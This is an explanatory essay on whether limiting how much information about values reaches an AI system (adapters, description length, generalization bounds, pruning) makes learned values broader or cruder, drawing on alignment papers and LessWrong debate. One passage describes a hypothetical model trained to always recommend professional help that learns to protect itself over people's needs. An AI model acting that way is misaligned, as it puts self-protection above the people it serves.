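# Would passing learned values through a low-bandwidth bottleneck improve how they generalize?

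## What it means to put values through a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a limit on how much information about values can pass from their source to the animal or AI system that acts on them. The source might be evolution, a panel of human raters, another AI model or a written document. A genome and a one-page code of conduct are both bottlenecks. Some researchers suspect that a narrow channel helps the learner, because the general point of a lesson takes less information to convey than its details and is therefore more likely to get through. Others expect no benefit from losing the details.

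Suppose a company trains a language model to be honest in customer service. The model learns to admit when a parcel is late, to avoid inventing refund policies, and to say when it doesn't have an answer. A hospital later uses the same model, with no further training, to answer patients' questions.

A value here is something a system tends to pursue or avoid across situations, as its choices show. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, in which values are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. So asking the hospital model whether it values honesty would reveal little. A better test is to see what it tells a patient who badly wants to hear something false.

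Breadth is how far a value learned in some situations also guides choices in different ones. The model's honesty is broad if the model tells a patient that the evidence for a drug is weak, even though no training conversation mentioned drugs. Robustness is how well a value keeps its content under new conditions, perturbation or further training. The model's honesty is robust if the model stays honest when a relative begs for a comforting lie, when a prompt tells it to play a quack, or after further training on sales copy. Crudeness is the loss of distinctions and exceptions that the intended value contains. A crudely honest model tells a patient the survival odds after the patient has asked not to hear them. This model could still score very well on breadth and robustness, because it applies the wrong rule everywhere and keeps it under all conditions.

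Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested something close to this case in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded honesty, openness to correction and similar traits into ordinary training. The model beat a comparison model trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 benchmarks. The improvement was also broad. When the team left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health questions graded by physicians' criteria. The model was more robust too, because hostile prompts degraded it less and training on bad medical advice spread less to its behaviour elsewhere. (The comparison model in that last test had received no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning in general may explain the result.) These experiments used no deliberate bottleneck,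 so broad and fairly robust values can evidently arise without one. Whether adding one would help is still an open question.

Telling a robust value from a crude one takes a different kind of test. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes one that uses clinical vignettes. The researchers reworded the value-laden sentences more and more heavily, then reversed the values in them. The models' decisions stayed the same under rewording but changed when the values were reversed, whereas a crude value would have led to the same decisions in both cases.

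### Where the limit can sit

Any compressed message needs a decoder, which here is whatever turns the short code back into behaviour. The table lists each place where a limit on values can be applied, along with its decoder.

| Where the limit sits | What it counts | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Bits of heritable DNA | Embryonic development |
| Trainable part of a model | Parameters, or adapter rank | The frozen pretrained model |
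| Internal representation | Information kept about the input | The later layers of the network |
| Teacher's labels or outputs | Bits per label, reward or text | The student and its training procedure |
| Written principle | Words | The reader |

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human genome holds about a billion bits, far too few to list the connections of the cortex individually.

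Developers often limit the number of trainable parameters by freezing a pretrained model and training only a small add-on, called an adapter. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change that weight matrix.

A limit on an internal representation instead restricts how much the activations inside the network reveal about the input, which information bottleneck methods penalise. A network can have compact representations without having compact weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the map from inputs to compact representations can itself have memorised the training set. Accounting for this memorisation takes an extra term for how much the map depends on the training data, and they prove that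 this term never exceeds the description length of the weights. A short code for the weights therefore limits memorisation, but not how much information about the input a fixed map preserves.

The form of training feedback limits how much a model can learn from it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer, whereas a demonstration carries every word, relevant or not. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested this difference by planting two-digit secrets in training data. An adapter trained on the full answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits. The same adapter stored none when it learned only from rewards on its own attempts, because the model rarely produced a secret for the reward to confirm. Presumably, rewards also can't teach a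 scruple that the model never displays.

The word count of a written principle is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model learns from the principle. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith discuss the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They worry that a model trained to follow this rule even where it doesn't serve the person might learn a much broader trait, caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Liu and colleagues trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each round of training shifted the models' behaviour across a set of 66 values. Similarity in how two values were worded barely predicted the shift (a rank correlation of 0.05), while similarity in the model's internal activations when it applied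 them predicted it much better (up to 0.45).

### Few dimensions, few parameters, few bits

People who favour bottlenecks often slide between these three, and they are different limits.

Researchers can sometimes steer a model between good and bad behaviour along a single direction in its internal activations. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept, so it doesn't show that goodness is simple. A commenter on the forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that a model probably has a single direction for "elephant" too. That wouldn't mean one 16-bit number could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them.

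An adapter can also have many parameters even if it changes the weights in only a few directions. A rank-1 adapter, the narrowest kind of LoRA, allows one direction of change per weight matrix. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, Tan and colleagues' rank-1 adapter still had 550,000 trainable parameters and memorised more than two bits of random data per parameter. That is over a million bits in total, enough to store a long list of exceptions.

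Parameter counts are also an unreliable guide to bits. Three LoRA adapters of about 37,000 parameters each stored between 2.0 and 3.1 bits per parameter, depending on which matrices they modified, while a trained prompt of nearly the same size stored 0.19. In principle, the number of bits per parameter has no limit. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) note in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a single weight with enough precision could encode an entire corpus. Keeping weights small doesn't prevent this. The number 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes far more bits to write than 1/10. Shuvaev and colleagues are interested in bits but use the parameter count of their artificial genome as a stand-in, which is reasonable as long as it isn't treated as the actual number of bits.

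### Description length and what the reader already knows

The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given code. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with strings of 10,000 binary digits. If the string just repeats 0001, a one-line program can print it. If it comes from coin tosses, the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about as long as the string. The same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and quite a short one in another.

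Conditional description length is the number of bits needed to describe something to a reader who already has certain knowledge. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines it formally as the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y, without counting the length of y. It can be far shorter than the description length without y. Morris and colleagues raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Those 208 bits were enough because the model had already learned arithmetic, so they didn't have to encode it. "Be honest with patients" is about as long, at 184 bits in ordinary text encoding, and depends just as heavily on what its reader already knows.

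The minimum description length principle, MDL, turns these lengths into a rule for learning. Choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data D to someone who already has H. If H assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(D|H), so data that H makes likely are cheap and surprises are expensive. In effect the learner pays for its rule and then pays again for whatever the rule gets wrong.

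Some invented figures for the customer-service model show how MDL treats exceptions. Suppose there are 10,000 graded conversations. The rule "say what is true and leave nothing out" takes 100 bits and gets 60 of them wrong. Correcting each error requires identifying one conversation in 10,000, which takes about 13.3 bits, so the corrections add roughly 800 bits, for a total of about 900. A clause protecting other customers' private details adds 80 bits but reduces the errors to 10, which lowers the total to 313. A further clause, for customers who have asked not to be told something (such as the price of a gift), adds another 80 bits but fixes only two errors. It would raise the total to 366, so MDL leaves it out. That omission is sensible in a shop, but in a hospital, where some patients ask not to hear a prognosis, it produces the crude honesty described earlier.

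Most machine-learning work uses a weighted form of the same trade:

error + λ × complexity

λ (lambda) sets how much error the learner will accept to save one unit of complexity, so raising it narrows the bottleneck. *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that at λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and only the fit to the data counts. In the invented example, with both terms in bits, λ = 1 is the same as MDL. The rule with both clauses scores best when λ is below about 0.33, and the bare rule scores best when it is above about 8.3. Shuvaev and colleagues also write their objective this way, but in practice they fix the size of the compressed network and minimise the error at that size, which is a hard cap instead of a penalty.

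What the complexity term measures also matters. Abudy and colleagues started a search from a network that already predicted strings of matched parentheses perfectly. With a penalty on description length, the search ended at a network of 113 bits whose test loss was within 0.1% of the best possible. With a penalty on squared weights, a standard choice, the network grew to 1,140 bits and its test loss was 10.7% above the best possible.

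### New cases of the same kind, and new kinds of case

Tomorrow's customers will mostly resemble yesterday's, so doing well with them means generalizing to new cases from the same distribution as the training cases. Doing well in the hospital requires generalizing under distribution shift, where later situations differ from those in training.

In theory, shorter rules that fit the training cases come with stronger guarantees on new cases of the same kind. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the standard bound. If the shortest rule that fits all n training cases takes k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. The bound holds because at most 2^k rules can be described in k bits or fewer, so a bad rule that short is unlikely to fit every training case by luck. For example,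 a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 conversations will, with 95% confidence, be wrong on at most about 0.7% of new ones.

The bound gives no guarantee for the hospital. Yang, Li and colleagues show how badly a learner can generalize, using a toy task in which it must accept a string only if it consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Only two strings of up to four digits qualify, 01 and 0011. A learner that has seen only strings that short can memorise those two, which may well take fewer bits than a rule that counts, but it then wrongly rejects 000111. Memorising them is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the designer intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that only tests with a clear distribution shift can expose a shortcut. For the customer-service model, "repeat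 what the company manual says" might be a shortcut to honesty. That rule is short and fits every training conversation, but it gives no guidance on a ward that has no manual.

Some limits do help under distribution shift. In the same work, two small networks learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One received the whole written calculation at every step, while the other received only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations 25 to 50% longer than the training limit, the network with the restricted view scored 99.3% and the other 24.5%. But the designers knew in advance which context was irrelevant and hid exactly that, whereas it is much less obvious what to hide when the goal is honesty.

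Opinions differ on how a bottleneck affects values under distribution shift. One view is that a narrow channel keeps the general aim and drops the accidents of training, which makes the values broader and more robust. Another is that the channel drops whatever was rare or hard to describe briefly, including needed exceptions, and so only makes the values cruder. A third view is that the channel's width matters little by itself, because the decoder, the training data and the choice of what to let through determine which value comes out.

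## The view that a bottleneck makes values broader

The case for expecting broader values from a narrow channel has three steps:

1. A short code has no room to store the training cases one by one.
2. Whatever it does store must therefore serve many cases at once.
3. What serves many old cases will probably serve new ones too.

Suppose graders mark 10,000 of the customer-service model's conversations as honest or dishonest. There are 2^10,000 possible sets of verdicts, and a 100-bit code can specify at most 2^100 of them. The code is too short to list the conversations marked dishonest. If a 100-bit rule still agrees with nearly all the verdicts, then they almost certainly follow a pattern that the rule describes. "Don't tell customers anything false" could be such a rule.

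The first two steps follow almost by arithmetic, at least when the rule fits the training cases well. The third is harder to establish. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with motorway driving. Copying a good driver's exact movements fails because the other cars are in different places each time, but knowing what the driver wants (no collisions, a mild preference for the right-hand lane) helps in any traffic. They note that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that a reward function, a formal statement of what an agent is trying to achieve, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

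Abbeel and Ng also tested the idea in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, split into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. One learner watched an expert, worked out how much each region was worth, and came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Another learner copied whatever the expert had done in each cell and needed far more demonstrations, since it had to learn about 16,384 cells instead of 64 regions. The first learner needed even fewer when they told it in advance which regions mattered. A compact description of a value did generalize better in this experiment, although Abbeel and Ng had already divided the grid into the right regions.

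### What the Occam bound guarantees

The bound in the previous section covered only rules that fit every training case. A more general version, often called an Occam bound after Occam's razor, allows for mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

where L is the rule's description length in bits and N is the number of training cases.

The square root comes from dividing a total failure probability, δ, among the rules. If a rule is chosen before anyone has seen the data, the chance that its training error understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Each rule of L bits gets a share δ × 2^(−L) of the total failure probability. These shares add up to no more than δ, provided that no rule's code is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2Nt²) equal to a rule's share and solving for t gives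 the square root. Longer rules get smaller shares, so they need a wider margin.

With 10,000 conversations and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.06 for a 100-bit rule and about 0.59 for a 10,000-bit rule. With 95% confidence, a 100-bit rule that gets 2% of the training conversations wrong will get at most about 8% of new ones wrong. For a 10,000-bit rule that gets every training conversation right, the guarantee is only that it will get at most about 59% of new ones wrong, which is worse than a coin toss. A rule that long could have memorized the training verdicts, since 10,000 bits is exactly enough to store one for each conversation.

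The length of the rule a network learns matters for generalization, not the network's size or the other rules it could have expressed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes this point about very large models, which can have strong generalization guarantees if their training error is low and they compress to a small size.

Like the simpler bound, this one assumes no distribution shift, so it doesn't apply to the hospital case. It is also only an upper limit on error, so a long rule may still do well on new cases even if its guarantee is useless.

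### How tight the bounds are for language models

A generalization bound is vacuous if it permits the worst possible error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, covering models with up to about 800 million parameters. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds held only for heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. The later paper reached models with 70 billion parameters by counting individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as data points instead of whole documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) showed that the bound on the gap between training and test performance shrinks as models grow, if the training data grows in proportion.

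*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) currently gives the tightest bounds for billion-parameter models. In its method, a student model generates candidate training texts, a teacher model picks the ones the student will train on, and the code records only the picks. Anyone who has the untrained student and the same random seed can replay the training run from that record. Recording a pick takes few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's, so most of the code's length comes from what the student has yet to learn.

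For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this takes roughly one bit per parameter, or about a twentieth of a bit per token of training text. The number of bits per parameter falls as models get bigger, and at a fixed level of performance, larger models compress to fewer bits in total than smaller ones. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the complexity term rose faster than the training loss fell, and the guarantee was best after about one pass. This fits the first step of the argument, since memorising particular texts takes bits.

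Still, the researchers measured how short a description could be without forcing the models to be simple. The result therefore shows that good predictors of text are compressible, but not whether compressing a model would make it predict better. Predicting text is also different from having values.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, come closer on both counts. They worked with safety judges, which are models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe, and they did impose a limit. Their smallest adapter for Llama Guard 3, a judge with eight billion parameters and 32 layers, trains one number per layer. At two bits per number plus 16 bits for a shared scale, the adaptation takes 80 bits. With 792 training examples, the size of their smallest dataset, the simple formula above gives an added term of about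 0.19. Their own bound is related to that formula but tighter.

On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled answers, ordinary LoRA adapters took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and the guaranteed upper limit on their error was 1.000, which guarantees nothing. The tiny adapters lowered that limit to between 0.169 and 0.226, depending on the judge. But their actual error on test cases was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary LoRA, even though these cases were of the kind they had trained on. Most of the increase came from training so few numbers, and was there before the researchers rounded them.

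This is a problem for anyone who treats a better bound as evidence of better generalization. A bottleneck could still help in situations unlike training, which Lamb and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover, so the argument isn't refuted. Even changing the judged model's system prompt would void the guarantee. One pattern in their results does favour a tighter bottleneck when training examples are scarce. Rounding the adapter's numbers to two bits gave better guarantees than rounding to four on the two datasets with fewer than 1,500 examples, but worse guarantees on the two larger datasets.

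For a written principle, the guarantee also depends on the choice of code. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) observes that treating all possible prompts as equally likely can make the bounds vacuous when there are few examples. In a hypothetical case, a 50-token principle drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 780 bits to encode if every token is equally likely. If a language model's predictions reduce this to 3 bits per token, the same principle takes 150 bits. With 1,000 examples, the shorter encoding reduces the added term from about 0.52 to about 0.23.

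### The forum post and its 20 billion demonstrations

Another argument for bottlenecks is that they make values easier for someone else to learn. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 January 2026, Gunnar_Zarncke claims that human values are alignable only because evolution passed motivation through a few low-bandwidth channels. Gunnar_Zarncke suggests that this lossy compression would produce the inconsistency people often worry about in human values, and that it also makes those values simple enough to learn. Gunnar_Zarncke reports spending a few hours on the work and being confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

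The numbers come from Abbeel and Ng's theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what an agent is pursuing from how it behaves. Suppose the agent's reward is a weighted sum of k features, such as "just hit another car" or "is in the right-hand lane". An observer who wants to perform nearly as well as the agent, by the agent's own standards, will have enough demonstrations if their number m satisfies

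m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the shortfall in total reward that the observer will accept, and δ is the chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead.

The post uses ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, so ε(1 − γ) is 0.001, and dividing by its square multiplies the result by a million. The number of demonstrations needed is then 20 million × ln 400, or about 1.2 × 10⁸, for k = 10, and 2 billion × ln 40,000, or about 2 × 10¹⁰, for k = 1,000. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples. Having 10 dimensions instead of 1,000 would cut the number by a factor of about 200.

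The theorem states how many demonstrations are *enough*. Fewer may work, so it doesn't support "at least". For the grid experiment, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the theorem would give about a billion demonstrations under the post's settings, yet a few brought the learner close to the expert.

The tolerance is also much stricter than the post describes. It equates ε = 0.1 with 10% regret, but with γ = 0.99 the total reward can span a range of up to 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of that range. Allowing a shortfall of 10% of the range means setting ε = 10, which reduces both figures by a factor of 10,000.

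Even the factor of 200 depends on a step in the proof that could be tighter. Abbeel and Ng require the combined error over all k features to be small, so they estimate each feature to within ε/(2√k), and squaring that puts k in front of the formula. But the theorem also assumes that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. It is then enough to estimate each feature to within ε/2 and choose behaviour that matches every estimate to within ε/2. With this change, k appears only inside the logarithm.

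| Version of the calculation | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's settings (ε = 0.1) | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Shortfall of 10% of the range (ε = 10) | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| ε = 0.1, each feature matched separately | 12 million | 21 million | 1.8 |

Under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred times as many dimensions may require less than twice as many demonstrations. The dependence on k would return if each extra value could have full weight instead of sharing a fixed total with the others. Deciding which assumption better describes human values would take evidence about people, which the theorem doesn't provide.

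### Easier to infer, or better at generalizing?

Even if the post is right that low-dimensional values are much easier to infer, that wouldn't show that they generalize better in the system that holds them. A thermostat controls only temperature, and anyone can work that out within an hour, but its "value" has no bearing on anything else. A good nurse may weigh hundreds of considerations, which would take an observer years to work out, and still behave well on an unfamiliar ward. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem, m is the number of expert demonstrations the observer has to watch, so it doesn't measure how the expert would behave somewhere new.

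The observer may not end up with the expert's values either. Abbeel and Ng stress that their method may never recover the true reward function, and guarantee only that the learned behaviour scores about as well as the expert's in the same environment. The method also works whether or not the values are good. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each, and the learner picked up "hit as many other cars as possible" as readily as careful driving.

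The inference argument does help if the observer and the learner are the same system, as when an AI learns human values from human behaviour. If those values have few dimensions, the AI can estimate them more accurately from the same data and will make fewer mistakes in new cases of the same kind. But the useful bottleneck is then in the humans, and limiting the AI to ten dimensions helps only if ten are enough to describe their values. If they aren't, the damage in Abbeel and Ng's analysis is at most proportional to the largest amount of reward that the features fail to express in any single situation. This bound is reassuring if the features miss only a little in every situation, but much less so if they miss a lot in a rare, high-stakes one.

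Gunnar_Zarncke concedes much of this, saying that AI systems are designed and may have no such bottleneck. If a system does have one, its alignment "might generalize, but not necessarily to human-compatible values".

### How many dimensions human preferences have

The post proposes a test in which people choose between pairs of options on value-related questions, to see how well N answers predict further ones. If values have k dimensions, gains in predictive accuracy should level off somewhere between k log k and k² answers, up to a constant factor. For k around 10, the post's estimate is that this happens near N = 150.

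It also cites two studies as signs that k is small. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied internal activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into its untuned base version. Copying only four principal components of those activations, the directions in which they varied most, shifted the base model towards human-preferred answers as much as copying the full activations did. The four components hold about 15% of the variance according to the paper's text, but 98.6% according to its results table. The result would be impressive at 15% but unsurprising at 98.6%, because Chaudhury would then have copied nearly everything. The experiment also used only one pair of small models and 80 pairs of answers.

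In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence. They took 550,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and computed the difference between the two in a reward model's internal representation. They then used each principal component of those differences as a separate scoring rule. With a small reward model based on Gemma-2B, the first component alone scored the better answer higher 73.5% of the time on a standard benchmark, about the same as a conventionally trained scoring rule (73.3%). This gives some support to the post's reading that a few dimensions capture most of the variation.

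The rest of the results point to more dimensions. Weighting 100 components to suit each category of question raised accuracy to 81.4%, and the gains levelled off only at around 100. Ordinary chat relied mainly on the first few components, but questions about safety drew on many of them fairly evenly. Some of the improvement also had little to do with the structure of human preferences, because 100 *random* directions, weighted in the same way, reached 78.7%. (With a larger reward model, random directions gave no improvement and the principal components gave a small one.)

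Two methods for personalizing language models assume that people's preferences vary along only a few dimensions. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) both learn a few basic reward functions from many people, then describe each new person by a short list of weights on them. Bose and colleagues report better predictions than earlier methods for people absent from the training data. Shenfeld and colleagues need only 10 to 20 answers to estimate someone's weights, and real users preferred the resulting responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This is probably the best evidence here that a narrow bottleneck helps, since a handful of answers gives a much better estimate when there are only a few weights to learn.

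Those results may put the bend in the post's curve at about 15 answers instead of 150, and Luo and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off after about 15 comparisons. An early bend could mean that human values are simple, or just that the model had already learned most of them. Fifteen choices between two options carry at most 15 bits, which is only enough to place a person among patterns the model has already learned, in Luo and colleagues' case from half a million other comparisons.

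The proposed test also predicts more answers of the same kind, so it measures how easily an observer can infer someone's values and gives little evidence of how broad those values are. A better version would fit a person's weights on choices in one area, such as money, and then predict the same person's choices about medical care. If ten dimensions predicted the medical choices better than a hundred, that would be direct evidence that a tighter limit makes a learned value broader.

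## The view that a bottleneck only makes values cruder

If a hundred dimensions instead predicted the medical choices better than ten, the result would support people who think human values are too complicated for a narrow channel. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that they are very complicated. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, sets out the thesis that if an AI couldn't learn anything more from humans, its goals would have to contain a large amount of information for it to do acceptably right things.

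The main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. An AI that wanted only happiness might give people a little freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. But a very powerful one would get more happiness from a vast number of brains set to maximum pleasure, so it would no longer have a reason to give anyone freedom.

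Arbital contrasts values with knowledge. Evolution selected humans for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same abilities later produced general relativity, because one short principle (prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence) works for both. If values have no such principle at their core, an AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems may still behave badly on the next one. The case for bottlenecks would then fail at its third step, because a rule that works for many old cases may not work for new ones.

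Yudkowsky also thinks that value is fragile. If fully specifying a worthwhile life takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, perhaps because the missing bytes required someone to be conscious. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing a friend's phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't reach someone very similar to the friend.

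The alignment researcher John Wentworth similarly describes the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow the search for an acceptable system. Each bit halves the number of candidates. The 50 missing bytes in the example are 400 bits, so 2^400 different specifications are consistent with everything that got through the channel.

### How many bits is many?

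Nobody has measured how many bits human values take, and the 1,000 bytes are only an illustration. At 8,000 bits, they would fit easily through most of the bottlenecks that engineers use. The rank-1 adapter described earlier, for example, stored over a million bits. Morris and colleagues' 208-bit adapter would be too small, though it might be enough if the pretrained model already encoded most of what people care about.

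Arbital argues that we shouldn't expect a short formula for values because hardly any 1,000-byte strings compress even to 990 bytes. That is true of random strings, but English prose compresses well, and values shaped by evolution and culture are presumably more like prose than noise. Wentworth accepts that adult values are complicated but thinks the innate machinery that generates them from experience may be fairly simple. If so, a narrow channel could be enough for a learner that also gets the right experiences.

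A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* makes a different objection, using the chess computer Deep Blue, whose formula for evaluating positions had 8,000 parts. The commenter argues that someone who lost all of them but knew that the aim was to win at chess could build a new formula that worked just as well. Another commenter replies that human values are different because people care about the parts themselves. If Deep Blue had loved its parts, losing them would have been a disaster for it even if it kept winning.

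Each commenter seems right about some values. A hospital's rules on disclosure may mostly serve patients' interests, and a model that understood those interests could work out many of the rules. Friendship doesn't serve a further aim in the same way, so a model that had stopped valuing it would have nothing to rebuild that value from.

The fragility claim is also weaker than the phone number analogy implies. The same discussion quotes Yudkowsky as writing that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. So the damage depends on which bits are lost as well as how many.

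### Why rare exceptions go first

Under MDL, what goes missing is whatever saves too few bits. Suppose a clause for some exception takes b bits to state, and each case it covers would take c more bits to describe without it. If the exception comes up in a fraction p of N cases, the clause saves N × p × c bits in total. MDL therefore keeps it only if

N × p × c > b

If a clause describing an exception takes 200 bits and saves 5 bits each time the exception comes up, the exception must come up 40 times for the clause to break even. In 10,000 graded conversations, that is once in every 250. A clause for an exception that comes up once in 1,000 conversations covers ten cases and saves only 50 bits, so MDL drops it. If the exception comes up once in 100, the clause saves 500 bits and MDL keeps it.

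The inequality doesn't account for harm, because c measures only how badly the shorter rule predicts a case. Suppose the rare clause protects patients who have asked not to hear their prognosis, and the common one covers customers who want dates written with the month first. The model will write the dates correctly but upset the patients by telling them their prognosis.

More data would help here, since the rare clause would save 250 bits over 50,000 conversations, enough to justify including it. With a hard cap on the size of the code, more data may not help. Clauses then compete for a fixed number of bits, and five times as much data multiplies every clause's savings by five. The ranking stays the same, so the patients' clause may never be included.

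Developers can remedy this without widening the channel by weighting training cases by their stakes. If each of the patients' conversations counts five times, the clause saves 250 bits instead of 50, and MDL keeps it. But developers have to know in advance which cases matter, and those cases have to be in the training data, because no weight helps when p is zero. Under a hard cap, keeping the clause also means dropping something else.

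### Tests on compressed networks

The best-known evidence that compression drops rare cases comes from image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 image categories. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 categories shifted by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were far larger than the gains.

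The images that pruning affected most were already hard for the full network, which classified only about 40% of them correctly. Human reviewers judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images in each case. Pruning therefore seems to have removed some real distinctions, which is crudeness, and also some accidents of the training data, which is what supporters of bottlenecks hope for. But the pruned networks did worse on blurred, noisy and naturally misleading images.

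Medical images give a cleaner test of rarity. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that classify chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Their X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no disease and only 88 of the rarest condition, air trapped in the middle of the chest. With all four pruning methods, rarer conditions generally lost a fifth of their score after less pruning than common ones did. Two of the methods removed weights before the network learned the diseases, which is closer to learning through a bottleneck than compressing a finished network is. Khalid and colleagues deliberately counted all training cases equally, so their results don't show how well giving rare cases more weight would work.

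Large language models fit this pattern less neatly. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked them factual questions about famous and obscure subjects. The compressed models still did best on famous subjects, but they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. The effect was largest under one kind of pruning, where the share kept on obscure subjects was 23 to 40 percentage points higher than the share kept overall. The uncompressed models had answered far fewer of the obscure questions correctly, so those they got right may have been unusually easy to keep. The pattern was also less consistent on a second set of questions. Even so, these results count against a general rule that compression removes rare things first.

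Very small language models do seem to follow such a law. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At about 2.6 bits per weight, every model with fewer than two billion parameters defined 20 to 67% fewer rare words correctly than it had before quantization. Common words suffered less in all eight small models tested on both rare and common words. Most models above about three billion parameters were barely affected. Singh and colleagues see no conflict with the results on famous and obscure subjects, because those came from larger models and measured how popular a subject is rather than how often a word appears.

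The small models kept using words they could no longer define. Before quantization, one correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but when asked to use it in a sentence, it wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". A compressed model might similarly keep using the language of a moral value after losing the value itself, and a test that checked only for the right words would miss the loss.

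*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) comes closer to testing values than studies of facts and definitions do, because it includes tests of moral judgement and of choosing morally appropriate actions. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the compressed models kept between 72% and 100% of their original ethics score. Ethics scores mostly fell along with general performance, but safety scores, which cover things like refusing harmful requests, showed no relation to it. *ACE-Compression* (2026) likewise reports that broad exam knowledge often survives compression better than truth-sensitive behaviour.

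None of those 17 ethics scores rose noticeably, as some should have if discarding detail improved moral behaviour. But average scores can't show whether compression removed rare exceptions first. Also, most of these methods compress a model after training, whereas a bottleneck during training allows the model to learn its values in a form that fits through it.

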